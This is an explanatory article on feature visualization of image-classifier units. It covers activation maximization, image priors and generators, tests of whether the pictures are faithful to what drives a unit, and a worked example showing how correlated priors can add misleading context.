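# How to test whether feature visualizations are faithful, and how image priors can mislead

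## How a feature visualization is made

Feature visualization is a technique for studying what a neural network has learned to detect in images. A researcher chooses one part of the network, and a program constructs an image that activates that part as strongly as possible. If the image is covered in fur, the researcher has some reason to think that the part detects fur.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) starts with a precedent for the idea in neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel had to try images one at a time, but someone with an artificial network's parameters can compute how to change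 each pixel to raise a neuron's response.

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those in the layer below, using weights learned in training. The element that produces an activation is a neuron. In a convolutional network, the most common kind in this literature, each small detector slides across the whole image and produces a map of activations, one for each position. This map is called a channel. The last layer has one output per class, such as "bell pepper". Researchers visualize neurons, channels, class outputs, and directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Here, *unit* means any of these, and $a(x)$ is the chosen unit's activation on an image $x$.

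### Activation maximization

The usual method got its name, activation maximization, from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They treated the image as the unknown in an optimization problem:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\, a(x)$$

So $x^*$ is the image with the highest activation. Training a network changes the weights to suit the images. Activation maximization freezes the weights and changes the image, by gradient ascent:

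1. Start from an image of random pixel values.
2. Run it through the network and record $a(x)$.
3. Compute the gradient $\partial a/\partial x$, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel grew slightly brighter.
4. Move the image a small step along the gradient, $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\partial a/\partial x$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising.

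Erhan and colleagues kept the norm of the image (its overall size as a vector) fixed by rescaling the image after every step. Without this constraint, the search could go on forever. For example, the input to a first-layer unit is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, and doubling $x$ doubles the sum. With the norm fixed, the sum is largest when $x$ points in the same direction as $w$, so the best image is a picture of the unit's own weights. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) gives this closed-form solution and adds that nonlinearities make one hard to find for higher layers. Researchers can therefore check the search against an exact answer in the first layer, but they lack such a check for higher layers.

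Erhan and colleagues tested two kinds of network on small images, using 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural photographs. They ran the search from nine random starts for each unit, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit could easily have had many separate peaks. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, however, the searches no longer converged on one answer.

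To visualize a class output, one can maximize either the raw class score or the probability, which the classifier computes by exponentiating each raw score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximized the raw score, because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. But Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune point out that an image that maximizes the "hartebeest" output will probably activate the "impala" output too, and may even activate it more. They recommend maximizing the logarithm of the probability, which is higher for images that activate the target class more than similar classes.

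### Why the plain search ends in noise

On images of ordinary size, the unconstrained search produces something close to static. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran it on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a variant of the AlexNet classifier. The resulting image activated the output strongly, and CaffeNet classified it as a bell pepper, but no person would recognize anything in it. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) call the features of such images "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine structured patterns, and repeated motifs with no overall arrangement.

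This happens partly because a network behaves almost linearly over small changes to its input. If the gradient of the activation has entries $g_i$, and every pixel value shifts by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the activation, the activation rises by about $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, CaffeNet's input size, has more than 150,000 pixel values, so changes that are individually invisible can add up to a large effect. Adversarial examples, which are real images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, rely on the same property.

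The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) observe in *Feature Visualization* that layers which skip positions or pool neighbouring ones create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the search then copies into the image. They say they do not fully understand the noise.

The unit does respond to the static, so the search has not failed. Researchers discard the static because they want to know what activates the unit in the kind of images the network is used on, and $\arg\max a(x)$ does not restrict $x$ to such images.

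### Penalties and image priors

The remedy is to subtract a penalty $R(x)$ that is large for unwanted images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr)$$

Simonyan and colleagues used $R(x) = \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, which discourages extreme pixel values; $\lambda$ sets how much activation is traded for a smaller penalty. The classes became faintly recognizable. Yosinski and colleagues replaced the explicit penalty with a corrective operation $r$ applied after each step, $x \leftarrow r(x + \eta\,\partial a/\partial x)$. Shrinking every pixel value by a small percentage has the same effect as the squared-norm penalty. Blurring the image slightly removes fine noise without requiring a formula for the penalty it implies.

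Any constraint that favours some images over others during the search is an image prior. The term comes from probability theory, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune spell out the connection. Write $y$ for the event that the image belongs to the chosen class. The joint probability of image and class is $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, so the search maximizes

$$\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The network under study supplies the first term. The second term measures how probable the image is before considering the network's output, and it corresponds to $-R(x)$. Under this interpretation, using the squared-norm penalty is equivalent to assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve around the average image, which is a very crude description of photographs. With no penalty, every grid of pixels is treated as equally likely.

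Frequency penalties are one of several better image priors. They reduce fine noise directly, either by penalizing total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, or by blurring the image. They also weaken real edges, since an edge is a sharp difference between neighbours. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving edges, helps somewhat.

Another approach is to make the image robust to small transformations. The program randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step, so a pattern that works only at one exact pixel alignment no longer helps. Olah and colleagues report using 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and then up to 8 more, rotations of up to 5 degrees, and scale changes of up to 5 percent. *SALVE* (2025) uses nearly the same series of operations to visualize directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second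 network that re-expresses a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions.

Olah and colleagues also searched over the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, scaled so that all frequencies carry equal energy. This leaves the peaks of the objective unchanged but alters which peak the search reaches. They were unsure whether this counts as a constraint or only speeds up the search. The pictures look quite different with it, so it does favour some images over others.

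This 2017 recipe does less well on many later networks. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) used it to make class images for five classifiers, then had each classifier label its own images. Only 16 to 60 percent of the images, depending on the network, were labeled as the intended class. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but the result is consistent with the hartebeest problem, in which an image can raise its target's score and still raise another class's score more.

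### Searching in a generator's code

Smoothing and jittering act mostly on the relations between nearby pixels and do little for the layout of the whole picture. A "bell pepper" image made this way tends to show bits of pepper strewn across the frame. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, therefore stopped adjusting pixels. They took a generator $G$, a network that turns a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers into an image, and searched for the best code:

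$$h^* = \arg\max_{h}\,\bigl(a(G(h)) - R(h)\bigr)$$

The gradient now runs backwards from the unit through the network under study, the image and the generator to the code. Both networks stay frozen, and only the code changes.

Dosovitskiy and Brox had earlier trained this generator to reconstruct photographs from the activations of one CaffeNet layer. Each reconstruction had to resemble the original photograph, produce similar activations, and fool another network trained to distinguish synthetic images from real ones. Training a generator against such a network is the defining feature of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A prior taken from a model of real images is called a *learned prior*. More recent work, such as *DEXTER* (2025), uses a diffusion model instead of a GAN.

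The pictures were much more realistic than earlier ones, showing whole objects in believable settings. However, the 2016 team chose the penalty weight, step size and number of steps by trying many random combinations and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. They also reported no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was. Their tuning therefore selected for plausible pictures, which people find convincing but which may not be faithful to what drives the neuron.

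### From no constraint to real photographs

Olah and colleagues order all these methods by how strongly they constrain the image. Dataset examples are at the most strongly constrained end. They are real images picked from a collection because they activate the unit strongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write this selection as the same $\arg\max$, restricted to a fixed set of images. As a prior, this restriction gives every image outside the collection probability zero.

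| Constraint | What the search maximizes | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $a(x)$ over all pixel grids | Static that people cannot recognize |
| Frequency penalty | $a(x) - R(x)$ | Smoother shapes, with weakened edges |
| Robustness to transformations | Average of $a(T(x))$ over small random transformations $T$ | Clearer motifs, often repeated |
| Learned prior | $a(G(h))$ over codes $h$ | Nearly photographic scenes |
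| Dataset examples | $a(x)$ over a fixed set of photographs | Real photographs |

Despite the trouble that synthesis causes, Olah and colleagues give a reason to use it instead of relying on photographs, which mix the cause of an activation with whatever usually accompanies that cause. Suppose the photographs that most strongly activate a unit all show dogs. Eyes, fur and face appear together in each one, so looking at the photographs can't reveal which of these the unit responds to. A synthesized image can leave out anything that doesn't raise the activation.

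A single synthesized image can mislead. For unit 143 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, a plain search produced an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then synthesized several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges curving upwards, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture rather than heads. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Olah and colleagues warn, however, that rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

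Dataset examples can also mislead. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose nine most strongly activating photographs all showed dog faces. The channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. Their synthesized images partly revealed this, but none of the nine photographs contained flowers.

Researchers can also use synthesized images to form a prediction and then test it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and they obtained branches without birds. They then used an image editor to remove the bird from a real photograph that the network had captioned correctly. The caption still mentioned a bird. This test makes the finding convincing because the generator could otherwise have been the reason the birds were missing from the synthesized images.

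### The difference from attribution heatmaps

Attribution methods start from an existing image and mark the parts responsible for an activation, usually as a heatmap. Simonyan and colleagues presented both class images and heatmaps in one paper, and made both using the derivative of a class score with respect to the pixels. To make a class image, they started from a blank input and used the derivative to adjust the pixels over many steps, raising the score. To make a heatmap, they computed the derivative once for a given photograph and displayed its magnitude at each pixel, so bright areas show where a small change would alter the score most. Because a heatmap describes how the score depends on the pixels of one photograph, while a class image describes the class output without reference to any photograph, a successful test of heatmaps is not evidence that synthesized images are faithful.

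The term "feature visualization" can be confusing because, as Olah and colleagues note, it has also been used for attribution. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe projecting the activations from particular training images back to pixels as visualizing features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) uses both techniques, synthesizing a neutral image by feature visualization in order to score attribution methods against it. The safest way to recognize attribution is to check whether the method starts from an existing photograph and marks parts of it.

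### The call for evaluation

By 2019 researchers had a decade of priors and had mostly chosen among them by eye. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ended their survey that year by calling for rigorous ways to evaluate activation maximization. They had helped develop the generator method, and they warned that a powerful prior may raise the risk of misleading pictures, although in their own checks the generator could produce unrealistic images as well as realistic ones. In 2025 Görgün and colleagues wrote that exhaustive benchmarks and clearly defined metrics were still missing. Researchers therefore still face the 2019 question of whether a visual feature in a synthesized image came from the prior, the network under study, or both.

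## What a faithful visualization would have to get right

Whether a visualization is faithful depends on which claim about the unit it is meant to support, and researchers have used these pictures to support very different claims. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) collects examples. Erhan and colleagues thought the pattern that activates a unit most strongly could be a good first approximation to what the unit does. *Feature Visualization* went further and said the method separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely accompany them. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* (InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet) uses the pictures more modestly, as labels, because hundreds of neuron numbers are hard to remember, and a picture can be a good label even if it is wrong about what drives the neuron.

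At least six claims about a feature visualization need separate tests: the image activates the unit; each element in it helps cause the activation; the same elements drive the unit on natural images; the image is specific to the unit; it covers all the unit's facets; and it lets a person predict the unit's response to new images.

### Faithful and plausible

None of the six is about whether the picture looks right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations of language-processing models, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. A faithful feature visualization accurately reflects what drives the unit.

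A picture can have either property without the other. The static from an unconstrained search activates the unit but convinces nobody. The birdless branches that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune obtained for a caption about a bird looked like a failure, but they were accurate about the captioning network. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator trained on explanations written by people, which would produce convincing explanations with no guarantee of faithfulness. They consider a convincing but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case, for example when a judge relies on one for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

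They conclude that people should not grade faithfulness by inspection, since anyone able to tell whether an explanation is right would not need it. They also reject grading against human-supplied answers, because those reflect what the model *should* do. Suppose a "hartebeest" output relies on the grassland behind the animal. A faithful picture would show grass, and a grader expecting an antelope would mark it wrong. This objection doesn't apply to ground truth built into the network, because that is a fact about the network rather than an expectation of it.

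Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness judged by degree instead of as a yes or no. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input where it fails. It is more useful to measure how often it fails and on which inputs. Measuring faithfulness remains an open problem for language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

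### From activation to cause

An easy way to test whether the image activates the unit is to run it through the network and compare $a(x^*)$ with the unit's activations on a large set of photographs. If many photographs score higher, the search got stuck or the prior was too restrictive. Static also passes this test, so passing is only weak evidence that a visualization is faithful.

The claim about individual elements is harder. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that feature visualization establishes a causal link, because the search added everything in the image to make the neuron fire more. That would be reasonable if the search followed only the gradient of $a(x)$, but in practice it also follows a prior and sometimes a term that rewards differences between images. That term can introduce unrelated eyes. An element may also raise the activation early in the search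 but have no effect on it in the finished image.

A direct test edits the element and measures the activation again. There are two natural ways to do this, and they can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine both for explanations that pick out the important part $R$ of an input $x$. With $s$ for the model's score, $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input without $R$, and $x^{R}$ for $R$ alone, the measures are

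$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the part it marks as important should change the output a lot, and a low sufficiency score, because keeping only that part should nearly preserve the output. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

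They don't discuss synthesized images, but the same conflict could arise there. Suppose a unit's activation equals the larger of an eye score and a fur score, and an image has both at 1. Deleting the eyes leaves the activation at 1, so the eyes look irrelevant. Keeping only the eyes also leaves it at 1, so the eyes look like the whole cause. Both measurements are correct, because eyes are sufficient for this activation but not necessary. An experimenter therefore has to state the causal claim before choosing the edit. The edit can also distort the result, since a blank patch in place of the eyes is an unusual input.

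Unit 143 in layer mixed4a of GoogLeNet is a real example. It looked like a dog-head detector until more diverse images linked it to fur texture. The dog-head picture passed the activation test. The eyeless images showed that the unit doesn't need eyes, but eyes might still increase its activation when they are present. One could test this by covering the eyes in a dog photograph with matching fur and checking whether the activation drops.

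### From synthesized images to photographs

An element might drive the unit in the synthesized image but play no part in its response to photographs. *Zoom In* and its companion article *Curve Detectors*, by Cammarata and colleagues (2020), contain the most careful attempt to rule this out for a single kind of neuron. Cammarata and colleagues studied neuron 379 in layer mixed3b most closely. Its visualization shows a curve, but they point out that such an image is a "superstimulus" and that the neuron might behave quite differently at ordinary levels of activation.

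"Curve Detectors" breaks the claim "this neuron detects curves" into four narrower ones. Curves should cause the activation, rather than something that tends to appear with them. The neuron should keep responding when a curve's colour, brightness or radius changes. It should have no significant second function. Together, the curve neurons should cover every orientation.

Cammarata sampled photographs from every band of activation and, without seeing the activations, sorted more than 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way, and images with no curve. The categories separated cleanly by activation. Looking only at the photographs that activated the neuron most would have been misleading, because many of them showed clocks. The team also drew artificial curves, varying the orientation and curvature. The most effective drawings resembled the visualization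 and activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Sharp angles activated it less strongly, though the activation grew as the corners became rounder.

Other results are less clear. The neuron fires in only 11 percent of cases, usually weakly. When the team weighted each activation by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the total. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and misfires. In many of the photographs, they found subtle curves that Cammarata had missed, but they did so by applying feature visualization to the layer below, so this check is not independent of the method it supports. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift the activation by several standard deviations.

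Visualization is only one of the seven arguments *Zoom In* gives that these neurons detect curves. For the most demanding one, the researchers set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, based on their understanding of how the network detects curves, and check that the new neurons behave like the originals. Curves suit this kind of testing because they can be drawn from a few parameters. For a dog's head, the essay suggests rendering a 3D model from different angles, and it acknowledges that some of the other tests take a lot of effort.

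Geirhos and colleagues test faithfulness by checking whether a visualization and photographs of the same class activate similar units in the network's earlier layers.

### Facets and mixed units

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, use *facet* for each kind of input that activates a given unit. Their example is the "grocery store" output, which has to respond to both rows of produce and a storefront. They suspected that a single search builds fragments of different facets in different parts of the image. Each element of such an image may activate the unit, even though the combination never occurs in a photograph.

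Their method gives each facet its own search:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through the network and record the activations in a layer near the top.
2. Compress the records to two dimensions and group them into ten clusters.
3. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. Start activation maximization from each average instead of from noise.

For "movie theater", the method produced interiors with rows of seats and exteriors by day and night. For "bow tie", it produced ties on people and on cats. However, the starting image contains a blurred average of real photographs, so parts of the result may come from that average. The researchers also choose the number of clusters in advance, so the method produces ten pictures regardless of how many facets the unit has.

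Restarting the search from random noise is no substitute. Erhan and colleagues got consistent results from different random starts, which shows that the search was stable but not that the unit had only one facet.

The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* works differently. It penalizes a set of images for being alike, using a table of how often channels in a layer fire together:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{\text{positions}} c_i\, c_j$$

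Here $c_i$ is the activation of channel $i$ at one position in the image. Because the sum discards position, the penalty acts on textures and combinations of features more than on layout. For unit 9 in layer mixed5a, the penalty revealed several types of ball but did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

Those are all balls, but the diverse images for unit 55 in layer mixed4e show cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call a unit that responds to unrelated things polysemantic. More than two years later, *Zoom In* described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its list did not include foxes. Coverage is the hardest of the six claims to establish, because no number of visualizations can rule out the single counterexample that would refute it. The best test is to look for photographs that activate the unit strongly but match none of its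 visualizations, such as the flowers on a blanket that activated Yosinski and colleagues' dog-face channel.

*Zoom In* also uses the visualizations to argue that unit 55 is not responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share. This may well be right, but a viewer would miss a subtle shared feature in a picture. Drawings that vary gloss or curvature separately, like the artificial curves, would be a better test.

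Sometimes the remedy is to visualize something other than a neuron. *PURE* (2024) splits mixed neurons into purer features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that respond to curves at orientations the known curve neurons miss, a gap that faithful pictures of those neurons would not have filled. Language models have mixed neurons too, and Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuronScope* that descriptions listing a neuron's separate meanings track its activation better than descriptions written in a single pass.

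An image can also represent a unit faithfully without being specific to it. The network's top labels for two of the 2016 grocery-store images were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. Nguyen and his co-authors did not count this as an error, since many training photographs of grocery stores are full of fruit. Specificity matters when someone uses the image to describe how a unit differs from its neighbours. One can test it by running the image through the network and comparing each other unit's response with that unit's usual range, because raw activations are not on a common scale.

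### Prediction

A person who has seen a faithful visualization should be able to predict which new images will activate the unit. Geirhos and colleagues measure understanding by this kind of prediction, and they prove limits on what the input that most strongly activates a unit can guarantee. Several teams have tested whether people can make these predictions.

Successful prediction does not prove faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, although the heatmap reflects nothing about how the model works. Similarly, someone who believed that unit 143 detects dog heads would correctly predict its response to most dog photographs, because dogs have both heads and fur, but would get the spoon wrong. A useful prediction test therefore needs images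 on which the rival explanations disagree. Failure does not disprove faithfulness either, because a person may not recognize what a faithful picture shows.

### Requirements on the method

A method can also fail in ways that show up only when pictures are compared. It should produce different pictures for units that behave differently, and consistent pictures for the same unit when the random start or the prior changes.

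Geirhos and colleagues define an unreliable method twice, and the two definitions do not match. In words, a method is unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. Write $m(u)$ for the picture of unit $u$, and $u \sim v$ when two units behave the same. Then the verbal definition says that for some $u$ and $v$,

$$u \sim v \quad\text{and}\quad m(u) \neq m(v)$$

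Their own formula, which they introduce as a more formal version, is

$$m(u) = m(v) \quad\text{and}\quad u \not\sim v$$

A method could give the same picture to units that behave differently, or different pictures to units that behave identically. It could have either fault without the other. A method that returned a grey square for every unit would be consistent but useless for telling units apart. One that drew a picture from each unit's serial number would give every unit its own picture, even units that behave identically.

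The experiments demonstrate both faults. In one altered network, the pictures changed while accuracy on photographs barely changed. In another, all 512 units of a layer produced nearly identical pictures, even though they still performed their original, different computations on photographs.

"Behaviour" here means behaviour on relevant test data, which in these experiments was photographs. The altered units respond differently to synthesized images, so a picture can accurately show a unit's strongest input and still mislead about how the unit responds to photographs. "Behaviour" must also mean the unit's behaviour, not the whole network's. Two networks could produce the same outputs through different computations, and their hidden units would then need different pictures, although Jacovi and Goldberg found that many researchers assume models with the same outputs must reason in the same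 way.

Consistent visualizations can differ in their pixels. A unit with several facets can reasonably produce a different picture from each random start, so a fair test compares sets of pictures from many starts under each prior. If changing the prior turned fur into feathers throughout the set, the method would have failed.

In the table, "necessary" means that failing the test counts against the claim in the first column.

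| Claim or requirement | Test | What passing means |
|---|---|---|
| The image activates the unit | Compare its activation with those of many photographs | Necessary, not sufficient: static passes |
| Each element helps cause the activation | Delete the element, then keep it alone | Necessary, not sufficient: the effect may not occur on photographs |
| The same elements drive the unit on natural images | Vary them in photographs and drawings across all levels of activation | Necessary, not sufficient: other causes may exist |
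| The image is specific to the unit | Feed it to other units, each judged against its usual range | Neither: units can share inputs, and static can be specific |
| The pictures cover all facets | Search for strongly activating photographs that match no picture | Necessary if someone treats the set as complete, not sufficient |
| A person can predict new responses | Use images on which rival explanations disagree | Neither: correlated cues can help, and people can misread a faithful picture |
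| Different units get different pictures | Compare units known to behave differently | Necessary, not sufficient: serial numbers would pass |
| The same unit gets consistent pictures | Change seeds and priors, then compare sets | Necessary, not sufficient: a grey square would pass |

### Tuning by eye

Researchers developed most visualization methods by looking at the results. Crook (2021), in *Iterative Tweaking and the Interpretation of Feature Visualization*, a post for the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems, describes two nested searches. In the inner search, a program adjusts pixels to raise the activation. In the outer search, researchers adjust the objective and settings and keep a change only if the pictures become more intelligible to them, which selects for plausible pictures.

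How much choosing a setting for its plausible pictures improves faithfulness depends on the correlation $\rho$ between plausibility and faithfulness across possible settings. If the relationship is roughly linear, choosing a setting whose pictures are $k$ standard deviations more plausible than average raises expected faithfulness by about $\rho k$ standard deviations. If $\rho$ is zero, the best-looking setting is on average no more faithful than one picked at random. The 2016 generator team found that recognizability did not correlate with activation. That finding concerns only one of the six claims, but it gives no reason to assume that $\rho$ is high.

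Crook gives the example of noise removal, in which researchers suppress fine patterns because they look like errors. But nobody has shown conclusively that natural images lack those patterns, and if a network does use them on photographs, suppressing them removes part of what activates the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly warns that hand-designed penalties may introduce outside biases. A more realistic appearance still counts as progress. *Back to the Baseline*, for example, credits MACO, a recent method that fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in a dataset, with making visualizations more realistic.

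Tuning does not make every unit look meaningful. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that constraints improved the visual quality of pictures from a standard network's final representation layer, but the pictures still did not correspond to recognizable features. So when a picture is recognizable, that is probably due partly to the network.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that relying on intuition has sometimes produced only an illusion of progress. They worry that a neuron's visualization encourages people to assume that the image represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a clearly defined part of the task, and that its behaviour represents the network's. Even a perfectly faithful visualization would support only the first assumption.

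Crook recommends using feature visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and so do Geirhos and colleagues. Crook compares tuning a visualization procedure by eye to changing a statistical analysis until the result is significant. The final analysis may still suggest something worth testing, but its significance is no longer evidence. Similarly, researchers who keep only the procedures that make units look intelligible cannot use the resulting pictures to show that units are intelligible.

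## Why stronger image priors can mislead

Activation maximization without a prior searches for any image that excites the unit. Adding an image prior, even one that nobody has tuned by eye, changes the target to a realistic image that excites the unit, where "realistic" means probable under that prior. People tend to read the resulting picture as if it showed what excites the unit regardless of the prior, which can be very different.

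### Activation, realism and noise

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues build on the reading of a penalty as the negative log-probability of an image, and write one step of the search as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards one that activates the chosen unit more than the other units in its layer. The $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards a realistic image of any subject. The last term adds a little random noise so the search visits a variety of images instead of stopping at one.

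Older methods are special cases of this rule. The plain search sets $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ to zero. The search with a squared-norm penalty and the 2016 generator method leave out only the noise.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, first derived the rule, with the labels $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ the other way round. They needed a way to compute the realism term, since nobody has a formula for the probability of a photograph. They used a denoising autoencoder, a network that takes in a noisy image $x$ and outputs a cleaned version $D(x)$. If the training noise has a small variance $\sigma^2$, then

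$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} \approx \frac{D(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

so the denoiser's correction points towards more probable images. This worked poorly on pixels, and they moved the denoiser to a generator's code. They also gave the activation and realism terms separate multipliers because that worked better in practice. The original derivation has one multiplier for both, so the balance between the network and the prior is the researchers' choice.

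By Bayes' rule, $p(x \mid y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)/p(y)$, so the search favours images that are probable given the class. *Feature Visualization* points out that optimizing the prior and the class probability together recovers a generative model of that class. If the prior and the classifier were both perfect, a search for "cardoon", a relative of the artichoke, would return ordinary pictures of cardoons. Any other perfect classifier would give the same pictures, however it recognized the plant.

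### A two-feature example

A small calculation shows how the prior gets into the picture. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of two features, $a(x) = w \cdot x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Let $x_1$ be the amount of lawn mower in an image and $x_2$ the amount of grass, both measured from their averages in standard deviations. Suppose that under the prior the two have a correlation of 0.8, so their covariance matrix is

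$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A bell-curve prior with this covariance has log-probability $-\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top S^{-1}x$, up to a constant. With $\lambda$ as the weight of the prior, the search maximizes

$$w \cdot x - \frac{\lambda}{2}\, x^\top S^{-1} x$$

The gradient is $w - \lambda S^{-1}x$, and setting it to zero gives

$$x^* = \frac{1}{\lambda} S w$$

The unit's weights are $w$, but the picture shows $w$ multiplied by $S$. The table gives the result for four units, leaving out the common factor $1/\lambda$.

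| Weights on (mower, grass) | What the unit does | Picture with the correlated prior | Picture with an uncorrelated prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Ignores grass | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| (1, −0.5) | Responds less when there is grass | (0.6, 0.3) | (1, −0.5) |
| (1, −0.8) | Responds much less when there is grass | (0.36, 0) | (1, −0.8) |
| (0, 1) | Ignores mowers | (0.8, 1) | (0, 1) |

The picture for the unit that does not respond to grass still contains 80 percent as much grass as mower, because adding grass beside a mower makes the image more probable under the prior. A mower at strength 1 with no grass has a penalty $x^\top S^{-1}x$ of about 2.8, and adding grass at strength 0.8 lowers it to 1. The search adds exactly the amount of grass expected from its correlation with mowers.

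The picture is more misleading for the unit with weights (1, −0.5), because it contains grass, which suppresses the unit. Removing the grass would raise the activation by a third, from 0.45 to 0.6. Grass appears despite its negative weight because the correlation, 0.8, is larger than the weight's magnitude, 0.5. If the weight on grass were −0.8, the two effects would cancel and the picture would contain no grass, so a reader couldn't tell from it that grass affects the unit.

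The prior can also make the pictures of different units look alike. A mower unit and a grass unit with no shared weights get the pictures (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), which are only 13 degrees apart.

With an uncorrelated prior, $S$ is the identity matrix and $x^* = w/\lambda$, so all these errors vanish. Lowering $\lambda$ under the correlated prior would not have removed them, because it makes the picture more intense without changing the ratio of grass to mower.

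A learned generator also imposes correlations, even if the penalty on its code looks harmless. For a linear generator $x = Gh$ with a squared-norm penalty on $h$, the same calculation gives $x^* = GG^\top w/\lambda$, so $GG^\top$ takes the place of $S$. Real generators and units are not linear, so the exact percentages will not carry over. But the calculation shows that a search can find the exact optimum and still return a picture of something the unit does not respond to.

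### What a generator adds, leaves out and corrects

The lawn mower example comes from the 2016 generator paper, in which Nguyen and colleagues argued that grass in a synthesized mower image is better evidence that the unit responds to grass than grass in a photograph is. This inference would be good with an uncorrelated prior. But their generator had learned from ImageNet photographs. If mowers usually stand on grass in those photographs, the generator could add a lawn even for a unit that puts no weight on grass. Such added context is the most direct consequence of a correlated prior.

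A generator can also leave features out. If it never varies some feature, that feature's row in $S$ is all zeros, and the feature will be missing from the picture however strongly the unit responds to it. Nguyen and colleagues compared their generator's pictures of hidden units with those from an older method. The generator's colours and textures looked more realistic, but it drew the faces of people and other animals badly, so someone relying on it alone might not recognize a unit that responds to faces. They also clipped every number in the code to between zero and three standard deviations, a range they took from real photographs. This substantially improved the images but ruled out any picture that needs a code outside that range.

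Searching through text prompts restricts the images further. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that steering a diffusion model through its prompt can only reach images that some prompt produces. Many features inside a vision network are too fine-grained or too mixed to describe in words. This may be why prompt-based methods can work for class outputs but fail on internal units.

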